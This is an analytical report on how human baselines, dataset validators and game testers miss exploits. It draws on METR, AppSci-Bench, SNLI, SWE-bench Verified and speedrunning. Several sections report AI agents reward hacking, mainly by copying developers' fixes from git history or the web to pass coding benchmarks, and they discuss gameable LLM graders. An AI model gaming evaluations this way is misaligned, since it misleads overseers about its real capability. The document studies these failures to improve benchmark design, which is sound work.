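### Two baselines compared

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent baseline. It has seven tasks in which an AI agent must build another agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices. The builder learns the requirements by questioning a language model that simulates a business user and has access to the company's policies. Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it.

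The table compares the AppSci-Bench and METR baselines with STREAM's requirements. For METR, "not mentioned" means absent from its June 2025 post and the contributor's account. For AppSci-Bench, it means absent from the section and appendix that describe the baseline.

| | STREAM | METR, 2025 | AppSci-Bench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Required | 286 successes in 558 attempts | Both attempts at each task, from 0.09 to 0.99 |
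| Time | Time allowed; for full credit, time spent | Average of successful attempts, mostly with an eight-hour cut-off | Soft four-hour limit; time spent not mentioned |
| Qualifications | Required | About five years' relevant experience | Applied scientists; no further details |
| Conditions | Resources; for full credit, motivation | Same environment as agents; bonuses; AI help on RE-Bench | Close to the agents' conditions; AI help; benchmark's code off limits |
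| Screen or command record | Not requested | Close scrutiny; type of record not mentioned | Transcripts of conversations with the simulated user |
| Shortcuts noticed | Not requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Shortcuts used | Only as a compliance problem | One case like the models'; rare late clock starts | Not mentioned |
| Debrief | Not requested | Not mentioned | Difficulty rating and reflection on the attempt |

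METR's post is about models, so METR may well have questioned its baseliners without saying so. The gaps in the AppSci-Bench column are more informative because Srivastava and colleagues were describing the baseline itself. They report participants' difficulties and mistakes but don't mention shortcuts. The participants may not have seen any, or may not have been asked about them.

The AppSci-Bench transcripts help explain how people reached their scores. Both people who attempted the invoice task scored 0.99, but one had 26 exchanges with the simulated user and the other had only 5. The transcripts show that both obtained 92% of the requirements, so the second person seems to have asked more efficiently rather than found a shortcut.

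In their reflections, several participants named the lack of labelled test samples as the main difficulty. This gave them a reason to look for samples with known answers, so their complaint is weak evidence that there were none in the part of the system they could see.

Before any scored run by a person or an agent, Srivastava and colleagues searched everything the agent could see for signs of leaked information. An automatic scan produced 348 hits, many of them harmless uses of the phrase "ground truth", and a human reader judged that none was a real leak. The agent also could not access the answers or the evaluation cases while it worked. Because of these precautions, the baseline did not also have to serve as a search for leaked answers.

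A leak check doesn't cover every exploit, however. On one of the seven tasks, a language model does all the grading, and a scan for leaked files won't show whether that grader can be manipulated into passing a bad answer. The human baseline might not show this either, because participants could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent in the comparison. If Opus 4.8 tended to write answers that passed the grader without being correct, this could have raised both the human and agent scores.

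### Longer tasks and fewer human attempts

METR's tasks have become much longer since its first study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, more than three times as long as most of the earlier baseliners could spend on a task. They cover baselining and difficulty estimation together in an appendix, and estimates matter more as tasks get longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones.

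Cost is one reason to rely on estimates. One of the 2025 study's authors told the HCAST contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines, and wished that every task had a baseline. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* discusses replacing human baselines with AI judges that estimate how long a task would take a person.

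A designer can get an accurate estimate without having anyone attempt the task, but she then loses the small chance that a baseliner will reveal an exploit and the much better chance that he will complain about a missing file or an unclear instruction. If she can afford only a few long attempts, she should learn as much as possible from each. In the million-dollar example, five minutes of questions after each of the 100 attempts would add about eight hours to the total of 3,200.

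Errors in the estimates may also matter more than they used to. METR put the easy version of the HCAST contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which can't both be right. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks that had estimated times, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models at the time failed nearly all of those tasks and the estimates therefore made little difference. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's agents, and models that can do 27-hour tasks will presumably complete many of these tasks.

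Open-ended tasks also change the problem because people often grade them. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. A researcher who reads a design can reject one that only looks impressive, which the sales task's checking script could not do. But a human grader can have exploitable weaknesses too, such as a preference for confident writing, and timing people on the task won't reveal them.

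### When measuring difficulty is a good enough defence

A designer could often fairly reply that a baseline is meant to measure difficulty, not security. If a typical programmer needs forty minutes to repair the sales program, that figure is correct regardless of what the designer left in the build folder. Asking baseliners to hunt for exploits during the attempt would spoil the measurement.

The defence works best when someone else is responsible for catching exploits. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, had leak checks. METR regularly looks for model runs with successful reward hacking and excludes them from its reported results, although it acknowledges it may miss some.

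A human baseline fails to measure a task's difficulty if baseliners have used exploits. In the earlier example, one programmer who printed the March totals reduced the average time by nearly a quarter. A designer who cares only about difficulty still needs to know whether her successful baseliners did the intended work.

Even an accurate human baseline is misleading when used to interpret a score that an agent got by cheating. If a programmer needs forty minutes to repair a program that reports March totals, an agent that simply prints the totals appears to have done forty minutes of programming, though it repaired nothing. METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem, and timing the baseliners more accurately would not have settled which estimate to believe.

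Exploits can also distort trends that errors in human times don't affect. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Exploits raise the horizons only of models that use them. Progress will therefore look too fast if newer models cheat more than older ones, and too slow if developers train models to cheat less.

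Finally, a designer can't use this defence if she also presents the human attempts as evidence that the task is robust. METR intended its trials to serve that second purpose when it designed its tasks, and Barnes intended the same for the run-throughs of contributors' tasks. Even a designer who doesn't make this claim may give the wrong impression. If she writes that thirty professionals completed the sales task without problems, many readers will assume that somebody would have mentioned an easy way to cheat, unless she adds that nobody asked them about one.

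## What human validators miss in language datasets and in SWE-bench Verified

Baseliners have a task to finish, which gives them little reason to look for exploits. Validators can miss exploits too, even though they are paid to find faults and read finished items, often with the answers or tests beside them. They mostly answer the questions the designer gives them, which usually concern one item at a time, such as whether a label is right or whether the tests would accept any good solution. They can answer such questions carefully and still approve a dataset with a large loophole, as happened with SNLI, a language dataset from 2015, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark from 2024.

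### How crowdworkers wrote and checked SNLI

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". It labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true.

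In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains about 570,000 of these pairs. They recruited about 2,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each, based on the two dogs.

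Other workers then checked about a tenth of the pairs, labeling them in batches of five. Four of these validators labeled each pair, which gave it five labels including the author's. Some people in an early batch had guessed at random, so Bowman and colleagues restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The majority label matched the author's 91% of the time.

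This was a serious check, and it gives good evidence that the labels are right. But the validators only chose the label that fitted each pair. Nobody asked whether a system could find the label without reading the premise.

### A classifier that saw half of each item

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each sentence as a collection of words and two-word phrases. The classifier never saw a premise, so it could not judge whether one sentence followed from another, yet it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

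This is a partial-input test. The researcher removes something that an honest solution needs and sees how much of the score remains.

The classifier relied on annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people write a dataset's examples that give away the answers. Workers who needed a false caption for a photo of people doing something could write that the people were asleep, so "sleeping" became a sign of contradiction. So did "nobody" and "no", and even "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Workers often added a reason or purpose to write a caption that might be true, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For a caption that was definitely true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise.

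These workers were cooperative. Someone who wrote that the man was sleeping had supplied a definitely false caption, as the instructions asked. Bowman and colleagues had noticed a few people reusing the same sentence for many photos and warned against it in their list of frequently asked questions, but workers could still reuse the same idea in a new sentence.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets, using a neural network instead of a word-counting classifier. On six of them, the network was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

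| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Score from the hypothesis alone | Score from the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SciTail | Researchers converted school science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |

SPR shows that crowdworkers aren't always to blame for shortcuts. Its hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The network could often get these right from general knowledge, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this wrong in the way that counting the word "nobody" is, but they note that such items don't test whether a system can use the premise. Here, as with the ten-line program in the sales task, whether a shortcut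 is an exploit depends on what the designer wants to measure.

### Why reading fifty items doesn't reveal the pattern

To find the give-away words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of items that have both the word and the label, and the denominator is the share that would have both if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero when a word gives no information about the label. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 means that the word and the label occur together twice as often as they would by chance.

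Suppose a dataset has 9,000 hypotheses, with 3,000 for each label. The word "sleeping" appears in 90 of them, and 80 of those are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 80/9,000, or about 0.89%. Since p(word) is 1% and p(label) is a third, their product is about 0.33%. The ratio of 0.89% to 0.33% is about 2.7, which gives a PMI of about 1.4. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those hypotheses were contradictions. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction.

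Suppose a validator reads 50 of the 9,000 items. There is a 61% chance that he never sees "sleeping" and a 31% chance that he sees it once. If he sees it once, he probably reads that a man inspecting a uniform is asleep and correctly marks the pair as a contradiction. He has only a 9% chance of seeing the word twice or more, and two sleeping people in 50 captions would hardly strike him as a pattern. In the full dataset, though, the word appears in 80 contradictions where chance would give about 30, which can't be a coincidence.

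A single word also improves accuracy very little. Someone who knows about "sleeping" can label 1% of the items with 89% accuracy instead of 33%, which raises the total score by about half a percentage point. The classifier reached 67% by combining many weak clues, including some that no reader would think of as clues. A validator who noticed one of these clues could reasonably have thought it too small to report.

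The number of items each person read can't be the whole explanation. SNLI's validators made about 228,000 judgements. If 30 people shared that work equally, each of them read more than 7,000 pairs and would have seen someone asleep dozens of times. Some of them may well have noticed the pattern, but their job was to choose a label for each pair, and the pattern would have given them no reason to choose a different one. Even a validator who made no mistakes would have approved SNLI because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, the fault lies in how the items are distributed and not in any particular item.

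The artifacts may even have made the validation results look better. Bowman's team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for contradictions and 0.60 for neutral pairs. Stock tricks, such as writing that everyone is asleep, produce plainly false captions, which people easily agree on.

### How to interpret a partial-input score

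A high score on a partial-input test shows that an exploit exists, but not that other systems use it, since a system that could score well without the premise might still read it.

Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three then-leading systems on all the items, with the premises included. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems relied heavily on artifacts and that people had overestimated them.

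However, the best system was right on nearly three-quarters of the hard items, even though clues in the hypothesis had led the classifier to a wrong label on all of them. It must have used the premise, or at least something the classifier had missed. Artifacts also may not explain the whole drop of about 20 points, because the hard items may include more pairs that are difficult for any reader. The systems probably did some inference and some guessing from clues, and the overall score of 86.5% didn't distinguish between the two.

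The loophole also came partly from the workers' instructions, which the validators read in a similar form and had no reason to question. The designers' example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset. Their example of a neutral caption, one that might be true, had puppies running "to catch a stick", and workers went on to add purposes to their own neutral captions. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed them. Poliak and colleagues add that nothing in the job encouraged workers to look for less obvious captions.

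Deleting the easy items doesn't reliably fix such a dataset. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a hypothesis is neutral or entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels, or using a program to flag overused tricks while people are still writing the hypotheses.

The Story Cloze test, which was meant to measure common sense, had a similar problem. A system reads a four-sentence story and chooses the right ending from two options. Poliak and colleagues describe how other researchers got the best results of the time by ignoring the story and comparing the writing style of the two endings. Sentence length, sentiment and negation were enough for high accuracy. A person who checked one story at a time would have confirmed that the right ending made sense and the wrong one didn't.

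These results are all from 2018 or earlier, and the systems involved are long obsolete, but replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write the hypotheses and found that classifiers could again do well without the premises. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. Mixing items from several models may therefore give a designer less variety than she expects.

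Partial-input tests take little effort, and they work even if no one has noticed a flaw in the task. For the sales task, the designer could remove the sales file from the container and ask an agent for the March totals. Nobody can calculate them without the file, so an agent that still gives the right numbers must have found them somewhere else, and she can look for the source. If the agent fails, she learns less, because it may not have opened the build folder.

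### What OpenAI asked its annotators

SWE-bench tests AI agents on old issues, usually bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the developers resolved it. The grader then runs tests that the agent can't see. Some fail until the agent resolves the issue, and the others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

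By 2024, OpenAI suspected that many of these tasks were unfair or impossible, which would make models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 experienced Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for the company. Each developer first had to pass a test on examples that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them reported a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest make up SWE-bench Verified.

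Few benchmarks have had such a thorough human review. The questions were mostly about one kind of fault, however. According to OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, reviewers had to judge:

- whether the issue was clear enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution;
- whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests;
- how long an experienced engineer would need;
- whether there was any other major reason not to use the task;
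- how confident they were in their answers.

The instructions put the question about tests under the heading "False Negatives", meaning good solutions that fail, and have no matching section on bad solutions that pass. The most severe answer does cover tests that are "too narrow/broad", but the surrounding text discusses only unfairness to the person solving the task. According to OpenAI's announcement, reviewers could use the free-text field to report tests that were easy to game. The instructions don't give that example, so a reviewer would have had to think of it unprompted.

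Reviewers also had little chance to see the agent's environment. They worked from the issue, the original fix and the tests, and the instructions include no step for opening the container. The instructions tell them to remember that whoever attempts the task "will not have access to the original PR or the tests". The PR (pull request, a proposed change to a project) is the developers' own fix. Reviewers needed this assumption to judge whether a task was fair, but it was false in a way they could not have discovered from the materials they had.

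### The fix in the repository's later history

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every earlier version along with a description of each change. To set up a SWE-bench task, the designers copied a repository and returned the files to the version before the developers' fix. However, the copy still contained later changes, so an agent that listed the whole history could find the fix and apply it.

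In 2025, users of the benchmark found agents doing this. In one run, an agent working on the testing tool pytest observed that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, people who identified themselves as members of the SWE-bench team said they had written code to hide the later history and believed it was sufficient. They had also read many agent runs without noticing the problem, apparently because only recent models had begun to exploit it. They then released new containers without the later changes.

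This explanation suggests that reviewing transcripts in 2024 would not have helped much either, because a loophole that no agent uses does not appear in them. Someone could have found it at any time by opening a container and listing the Git history, but that was not part of any reviewer's job.

In the earlier formula, each reviewer's chance of noticing this exploit (n) was practically zero, so three reviewers per task were no better than one. Other experts who examined the finished benchmark also missed it. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 especially difficult tasks by hand, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated from this that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Like OpenAI's reviewers, they were looking for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests. In describing the benchmark, they write that models receive the code from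 before the fix, and they do not mention the later history.

The loophole's effect on SWE-bench Verified scores is unclear. A team member wrote on Hacker News that it had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but another commenter pointed out that the team's published statement rested on a quick preliminary search. SWE-bench (2025) later checked how often submitted solutions contained the developers' fix word for word, ignoring comments. On average, a submission's solutions did so in 6.7% of the Verified tasks, and no submission exceeded 13% except one with a mistaken file.

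That is reassuring about wholesale copying but less so about occasional copying, because the SWE-bench team planned to question only submissions with a match rate above 20%. An agent that copied one fix in twenty could easily stay below that. An agent could also avoid a match by slightly rewording the fix. Many matches are probably innocent, though. Brand and Denain report that the quickest fixes change only five lines on average, and two competent programmers may well write the same five lines.

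### The same loophole in other benchmarks

SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks, also built from the history of real projects. Someone reported the same loophole there in 2025, but it was still affecting people's results the following year. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the score of a model in training at the AI company Poolside rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. This would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen, and they found that it was reading the fixes in the repository's history. They then found the loophole in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code for building the SWE-PolyBench benchmark.

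The team at Poolside found the loophole by working backwards from an implausible score, not by reviewing tasks. This approach works only when an exploit raises scores suddenly. If the model had learned to read the history a little more often each week, the rise in scores might have looked like ordinary progress.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how retrieving existing fixes affects SWE-Bench Pro scores for Cursor, a programming tools company. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and had searched the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Jain's team removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from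 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, it solved about 55% of all the tasks that way. Closing off the sources lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. A high rate of cheating therefore doesn't necessarily produce an equally large error in the score. The size of the error depends on how many of the tasks the agent could have solved honestly, which the ordinary score doesn't measure.

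### Faults that the annotators were asked about and missed

The reviewers weren't asked about the history loophole, so missing it isn't evidence that they did their job badly. OpenAI's later audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gives some evidence of how well they did it. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

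They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, and its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention. One issue described a single missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems.

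Reviewers in 2024 had instructions to check for exactly these faults. If 59.4% of the 138 tasks were faulty, then the benchmark had at least 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the total. Each of those 82 had passed three reviewers, any of whom could have had it removed.

One possible reason is that the instructions told reviewers to open the developers' fix and become familiar with it before reading the issue. Someone who has just seen a function called `get_annotation` may not notice that the issue never mentions it, much as the chess experts who had seen the shorter win overestimated how many players would find it. An ordinary cooperative attempt reveals this fault better than validation does, because a reviewer who had tried to solve the task first would have failed the tests and discovered the omission immediately.

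The audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a feature that the project added in a later version. No reviewer could have found this fault by reading a task, because it depends on what a developer later trains a model on. OpenAI had warned of the risk when it released the benchmark.

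The table separates the faults by what reviewers had been asked in 2024.

| Fault | In the 2024 questions? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject good solutions | Yes | 35.5% of the 138 audited tasks |
| Tests require features the issue doesn't mention | Yes | 18.8% of the 138 audited tasks |
| Tests accept bad solutions | Barely; mainly through the free-text field | Maintainers would reject many solutions that pass |
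| Agents can read the fix in the later history | No; reviewers were to assume they couldn't | Agents did so in 2025 |
| Models remember the fix from training | No | Every model tested remembered details of some tasks |

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed the automated tests and rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a working fix because it is badly written, so not all of the rejected solutions were wrong, and few are likely to have been deliberate exploits. But the rejections show that passing the tests is easier than satisfying the maintainers. Nobody had asked the 2024 reviewers whether an agent could pass by interfering with the test files, which adversarial testing later showed was possible.

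### What changed when reviewers had a category for weak tests

After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken in the agents' investigation and 249 in the engineers' review.

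This time, the engineers were trained on a list of possible faults that included "low-coverage tests", which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. In 2024, reviewers would have had to raise this fault on their own initiative. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

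The comparison with 2024 is rough, because the benchmark was different and the engineers could also consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. It is still consistent with the idea that reviewers can find weak tests when asked about them. Asking adds little work, since reviewers are already reading the tests.

Adding faults to a checklist helps reviewers find only those faults. None of the four categories in the OpenAI audit covers fixes that an agent can look up, although Adams and colleagues and Jain both found agents doing this in this benchmark. The investigating agents had access to each task's repository and environment, so they were much better placed than the 2024 reviewers to find a leaked fix, but their job was mainly to separate reasonable ambiguity from missing requirements.

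The choice of tasks to audit can also hide exploits. Brand and Denain checked tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified used tasks that o3 often failed. This is a sensible way to find unfair tests, which cause failures, but the tasks where agents exploit a loophole most reliably are the least likely to be sampled, because a working exploit lets the agent pass. An auditor looking for exploits would do better to start with successful runs, especially on tasks that should have been too hard, as OpenAI did when it investigated the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved.

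## Video game testers and speedrunners

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified worked through a fixed set of questions and weren't asked to break the benchmark. Video game studios do pay testers to break their games, often for months, yet players still find skips, which are ways to bypass large parts of a game. If full-time testers miss skips, a pilot tester with one afternoon will probably miss similar exploits in a task. But studios rarely publish what their testers knew, so it's often unclear whether they missed a particular skip.

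### What game testers are paid to do

A TechSpot article based on conversations with about 60 testers describes a job that mostly follows a plan. Each tester on Grand Theft Auto V had particular missions or features to cover, and one group had to try everything a player could do with a taxi. In collision testing, a tester may spend ten hours walking into walls to find any that aren't solid.

When testers find a fault, they have to work out how to make it happen again, because programmers can seldom fix what they can't reproduce. Before release, the console's manufacturer checks the game against its own list of requirements. Microsoft, for example, required that players be able to open the Xbox 360 menu from anywhere in a game.

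Studios don't fix everything that testers report. They fix crashes first and mark many other faults "won't fix". A tester on Skyrim recalled that fixes were often not worth the time or risk, especially when the testers had been "doing something really uncommon or deliberately breaking the game". Many speedrunning skips depend on that kind of behaviour. The number of reports can also be very large. According to GamesRadar+'s *Why do developers release glitchy games?*, Microsoft's testers found 37,000 bugs in Crackdown before its release in 2007.

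Pay affects what testers report, as it can for METR's playtesters. Some studios set bug quotas. One tester told TechSpot that colleagues would hold back a major bug until Friday afternoon, hoping to get weekend overtime.

### What speedrunners look for

Speedrunners compete in categories with different rules. In the Any% category, they may reach the ending by any route the game allows, including by exploiting programming errors. Eric Koziel, quoted in Kotaku's *Why Speedrunners Use Glitches* (2014), treats a speedrun as an optimisation problem in which a glitch is just another way to get from one state of the game to the next.

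Scully-Blaker (2018), in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, distinguishes the implicit rules that players assume from a game's story and from other games from the explicit rules that the code enforces. Speedrunners break the implicit rules but obey the explicit ones, while a cooperative tester on the sales task obeys both.

A race in Super Mario 64 illustrates the gap between testers and speedrunners. Koopa the Quick challenges Mario to a race to a flagpole. If Mario is in the air when the race begins, the game doesn't start the clock until he lands. Players found that they could fire Mario from one cannon to another until he landed at the flagpole, finishing with a recorded time of zero seconds. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) classifies this and 236 other glitches in four Mario games, and attributes 45% of them to errors of timing or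 to the game losing track of its own state.

Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters, the players who look for new glitches, rarely use the automated methods of professional bug-finders. Glitch hunters study how the game's code works, try to recreate odd events that other players have reported, and sometimes repeat an action over and over in case something goes wrong. Players of The Wind Waker suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier before someone did it by accident, and they took several more years to repeat it.

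Many time-savers involve no error. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero, Link, often moves faster walking backwards than forwards. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (2021) describes how the scholar James Newman distinguishes such hidden possibilities from the exploitation of inconsistencies, such as passing through walls. Speedrunners often call only the second kind glitches, but the boundary is hard to draw. Ricksand notes that players voted on the rules for "glitchless" runs of Ocarina of Time because they could not define a glitch exactly.

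### How one skip came into use

Nintendo released *Ocarina of Time* in 1998. Normally, Link clears several dungeons as a child and more as an adult before he fights Ganon, the final enemy. Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in 'Ocarina of Time'* describes runs from 2003 to 2005 that took five hours or more and used few glitches. By early 2012, players had cut the record to 54 minutes and 2 seconds, partly by using a bottle to corrupt the list of items Link carries.

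On 19 February 2012, the player ChristianF23 posted a video about skipping the scenes at the end of a dungeon. A dungeon ends with a beam of light that lifts Link away. A player who jumped into the beam and pressed the buttons for a bottle and another item could keep control of Link while the game prepared to move him. If Link died or left through a door before the move, the player skipped a long scene.

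In the Fire Temple, this trick sent Link to the start of a different dungeon. Players called this a wrong warp and tried to work out why it had happened, even though it looked like a failed attempt to save time.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* sets out the answer. The game has a table of 1,556 entrances, each of which specifies a place and a position within it. When Link is about to arrive somewhere with a scene to play, the game stores a base number for the destination and a separate number for the scene. It then calculates

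entrance = base number + 4 + scene number

Opening a door at exactly the right moment replaces the base number but not the scene number. In the first dungeon, the Deku Tree, the door sets the base number to 594 after the beam of light has already set the scene number to 1. The result is 599, the number for the entrance to Ganon's collapsing tower, just before the final fight.

Players used the wrong warp before they knew about this route. Within days, they were setting records by jumping from the Fire Temple to the closing credits, and one run took 46:52. Then someone looking through the table noticed that the tower came right after the Deku Tree. Warping from there let players skip Link's adulthood, and in April 2012 the record fell to 34:59.

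A player who posted a tool-assisted run on TASVideos made it in about a week. He credited two other players, r0bd0g and sockfolder, with discovering the wrong warp, and a third with explaining it to him. Their help was enough for him to use the skip without fully understanding it. He wrongly thought the destination depended on the last scene the player had watched, and another player corrected him in the comments.

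On 20 July 2014, Narcissa Wright finished the game in 18:10. Stewart (2014), in *Practical Imperfections*, calls the run the culmination of over 15 years of work by glitch hunters and speedrunners. Wright played live with a controller but beat the 2012 tool-assisted run by more than a minute and a half. Part of the gain came from using a Chinese version of the game, in which the text passes faster. The rest presumably came from two more years of shared discoveries, which saved more time than perfect timing on an older route.

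The Deku Tree route lasted until 2024. In a 2017 video, Daniel Baamonde loaded extra copies of a room and the game crashed at one spot. Scott (2024) reports in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina* that the crash puzzled the community for years. In 2024, other players worked out that the copies had overflowed the memory for solid surfaces, and that the right arrangement could turn part of a floor into an exit to Ganon's castle. The record in that category, which had 1,135 recorded runners, fell from 12:57 to 10:52 within weeks.

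Anyone could have seen the crash during those seven years without realising how it could be used. A game tester who encountered it would probably have reported it as a crash, and the programmers might have fixed it without anyone learning that it could lead to the ending.

### Elden Ring in under six minutes

Elden Ring players found a major skip much sooner. The game came out on 25 February 2022 and takes most players at least 50 hours. On 9 April, the speedrunner Distortion2 held the record at 12 minutes 13 seconds, and had cut it to 6 minutes 59 seconds by 12 April, according to Mein-MMO's *Elden Ring can be completed in under 7 minutes*. Another speedrunner, seeker, then finished in 5 minutes 58 seconds and has since gone below five minutes.

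The main reason was a glitch called the zip, which throws the player's character far across the map. In MGG's *Elden Ring*, seeker explains that the player walks while blocking, presses forward at a particular moment, and lets go when the blocking animation reaches its 139th frame. DBLTAP's *Speedrunning Is Changing the Game Industry* reports that runners time this with a metronome, which seeker sets to 107.5 beats a minute.

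Several things could explain why players found the zip and testers apparently did not. The game had sold over 12 million copies by mid-April, so players had spent far more time with it than any team of testers could. Some players were also looking for this kind of fault, and those who found it could teach others the timing. Or the testers may have reported it before release and the studio left it in. The dates of the records are consistent with all of these explanations.

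### How much do extra hours of play explain?

Testers spend a lot of time on big games. In Nintendo's *Battles Are Puzzles Too*, the makers of the Zelda game Skyward Sword say its testers commonly played for 600 to 700 hours and some reached 1,000. At that rate, 300 testers would play for about 200,000 hours, while a million buyers who each played for only 20 hours would play for 20 million.

Suppose that a fault turns up once per million hours of play on average, whoever is playing. The chance that it appears at least once in T hours is

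1 − e^(−T/1,000,000)

If a glitch appears on average once per million hours of play, the chance that it appears during 200,000 hours of testing is about 18%. The chance that it never appears in 20 million hours of play after release is about 2 in a billion. Testers as careful and determined as the players would still usually miss it.

In the role-playing game The Outer Worlds, a bug killed the player's companions in places where they should have been safe. Vice's *The Story of Fixing This ‘Outer Worlds’ Bug Is So Frickin’ Cool* reports that the developers seldom saw the bug before release and expected no trouble from it, but many players then ran into it.

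However, players who meet a fault may not report it. In 20 million hours, players would meet the hypothetical fault about 20 times. If only one in a hundred of those who met it told anyone, the chance of a report would be about 18%, the same as for testers who report everything. Speedrunners, by contrast, recognise a useful accident and want to publish it.

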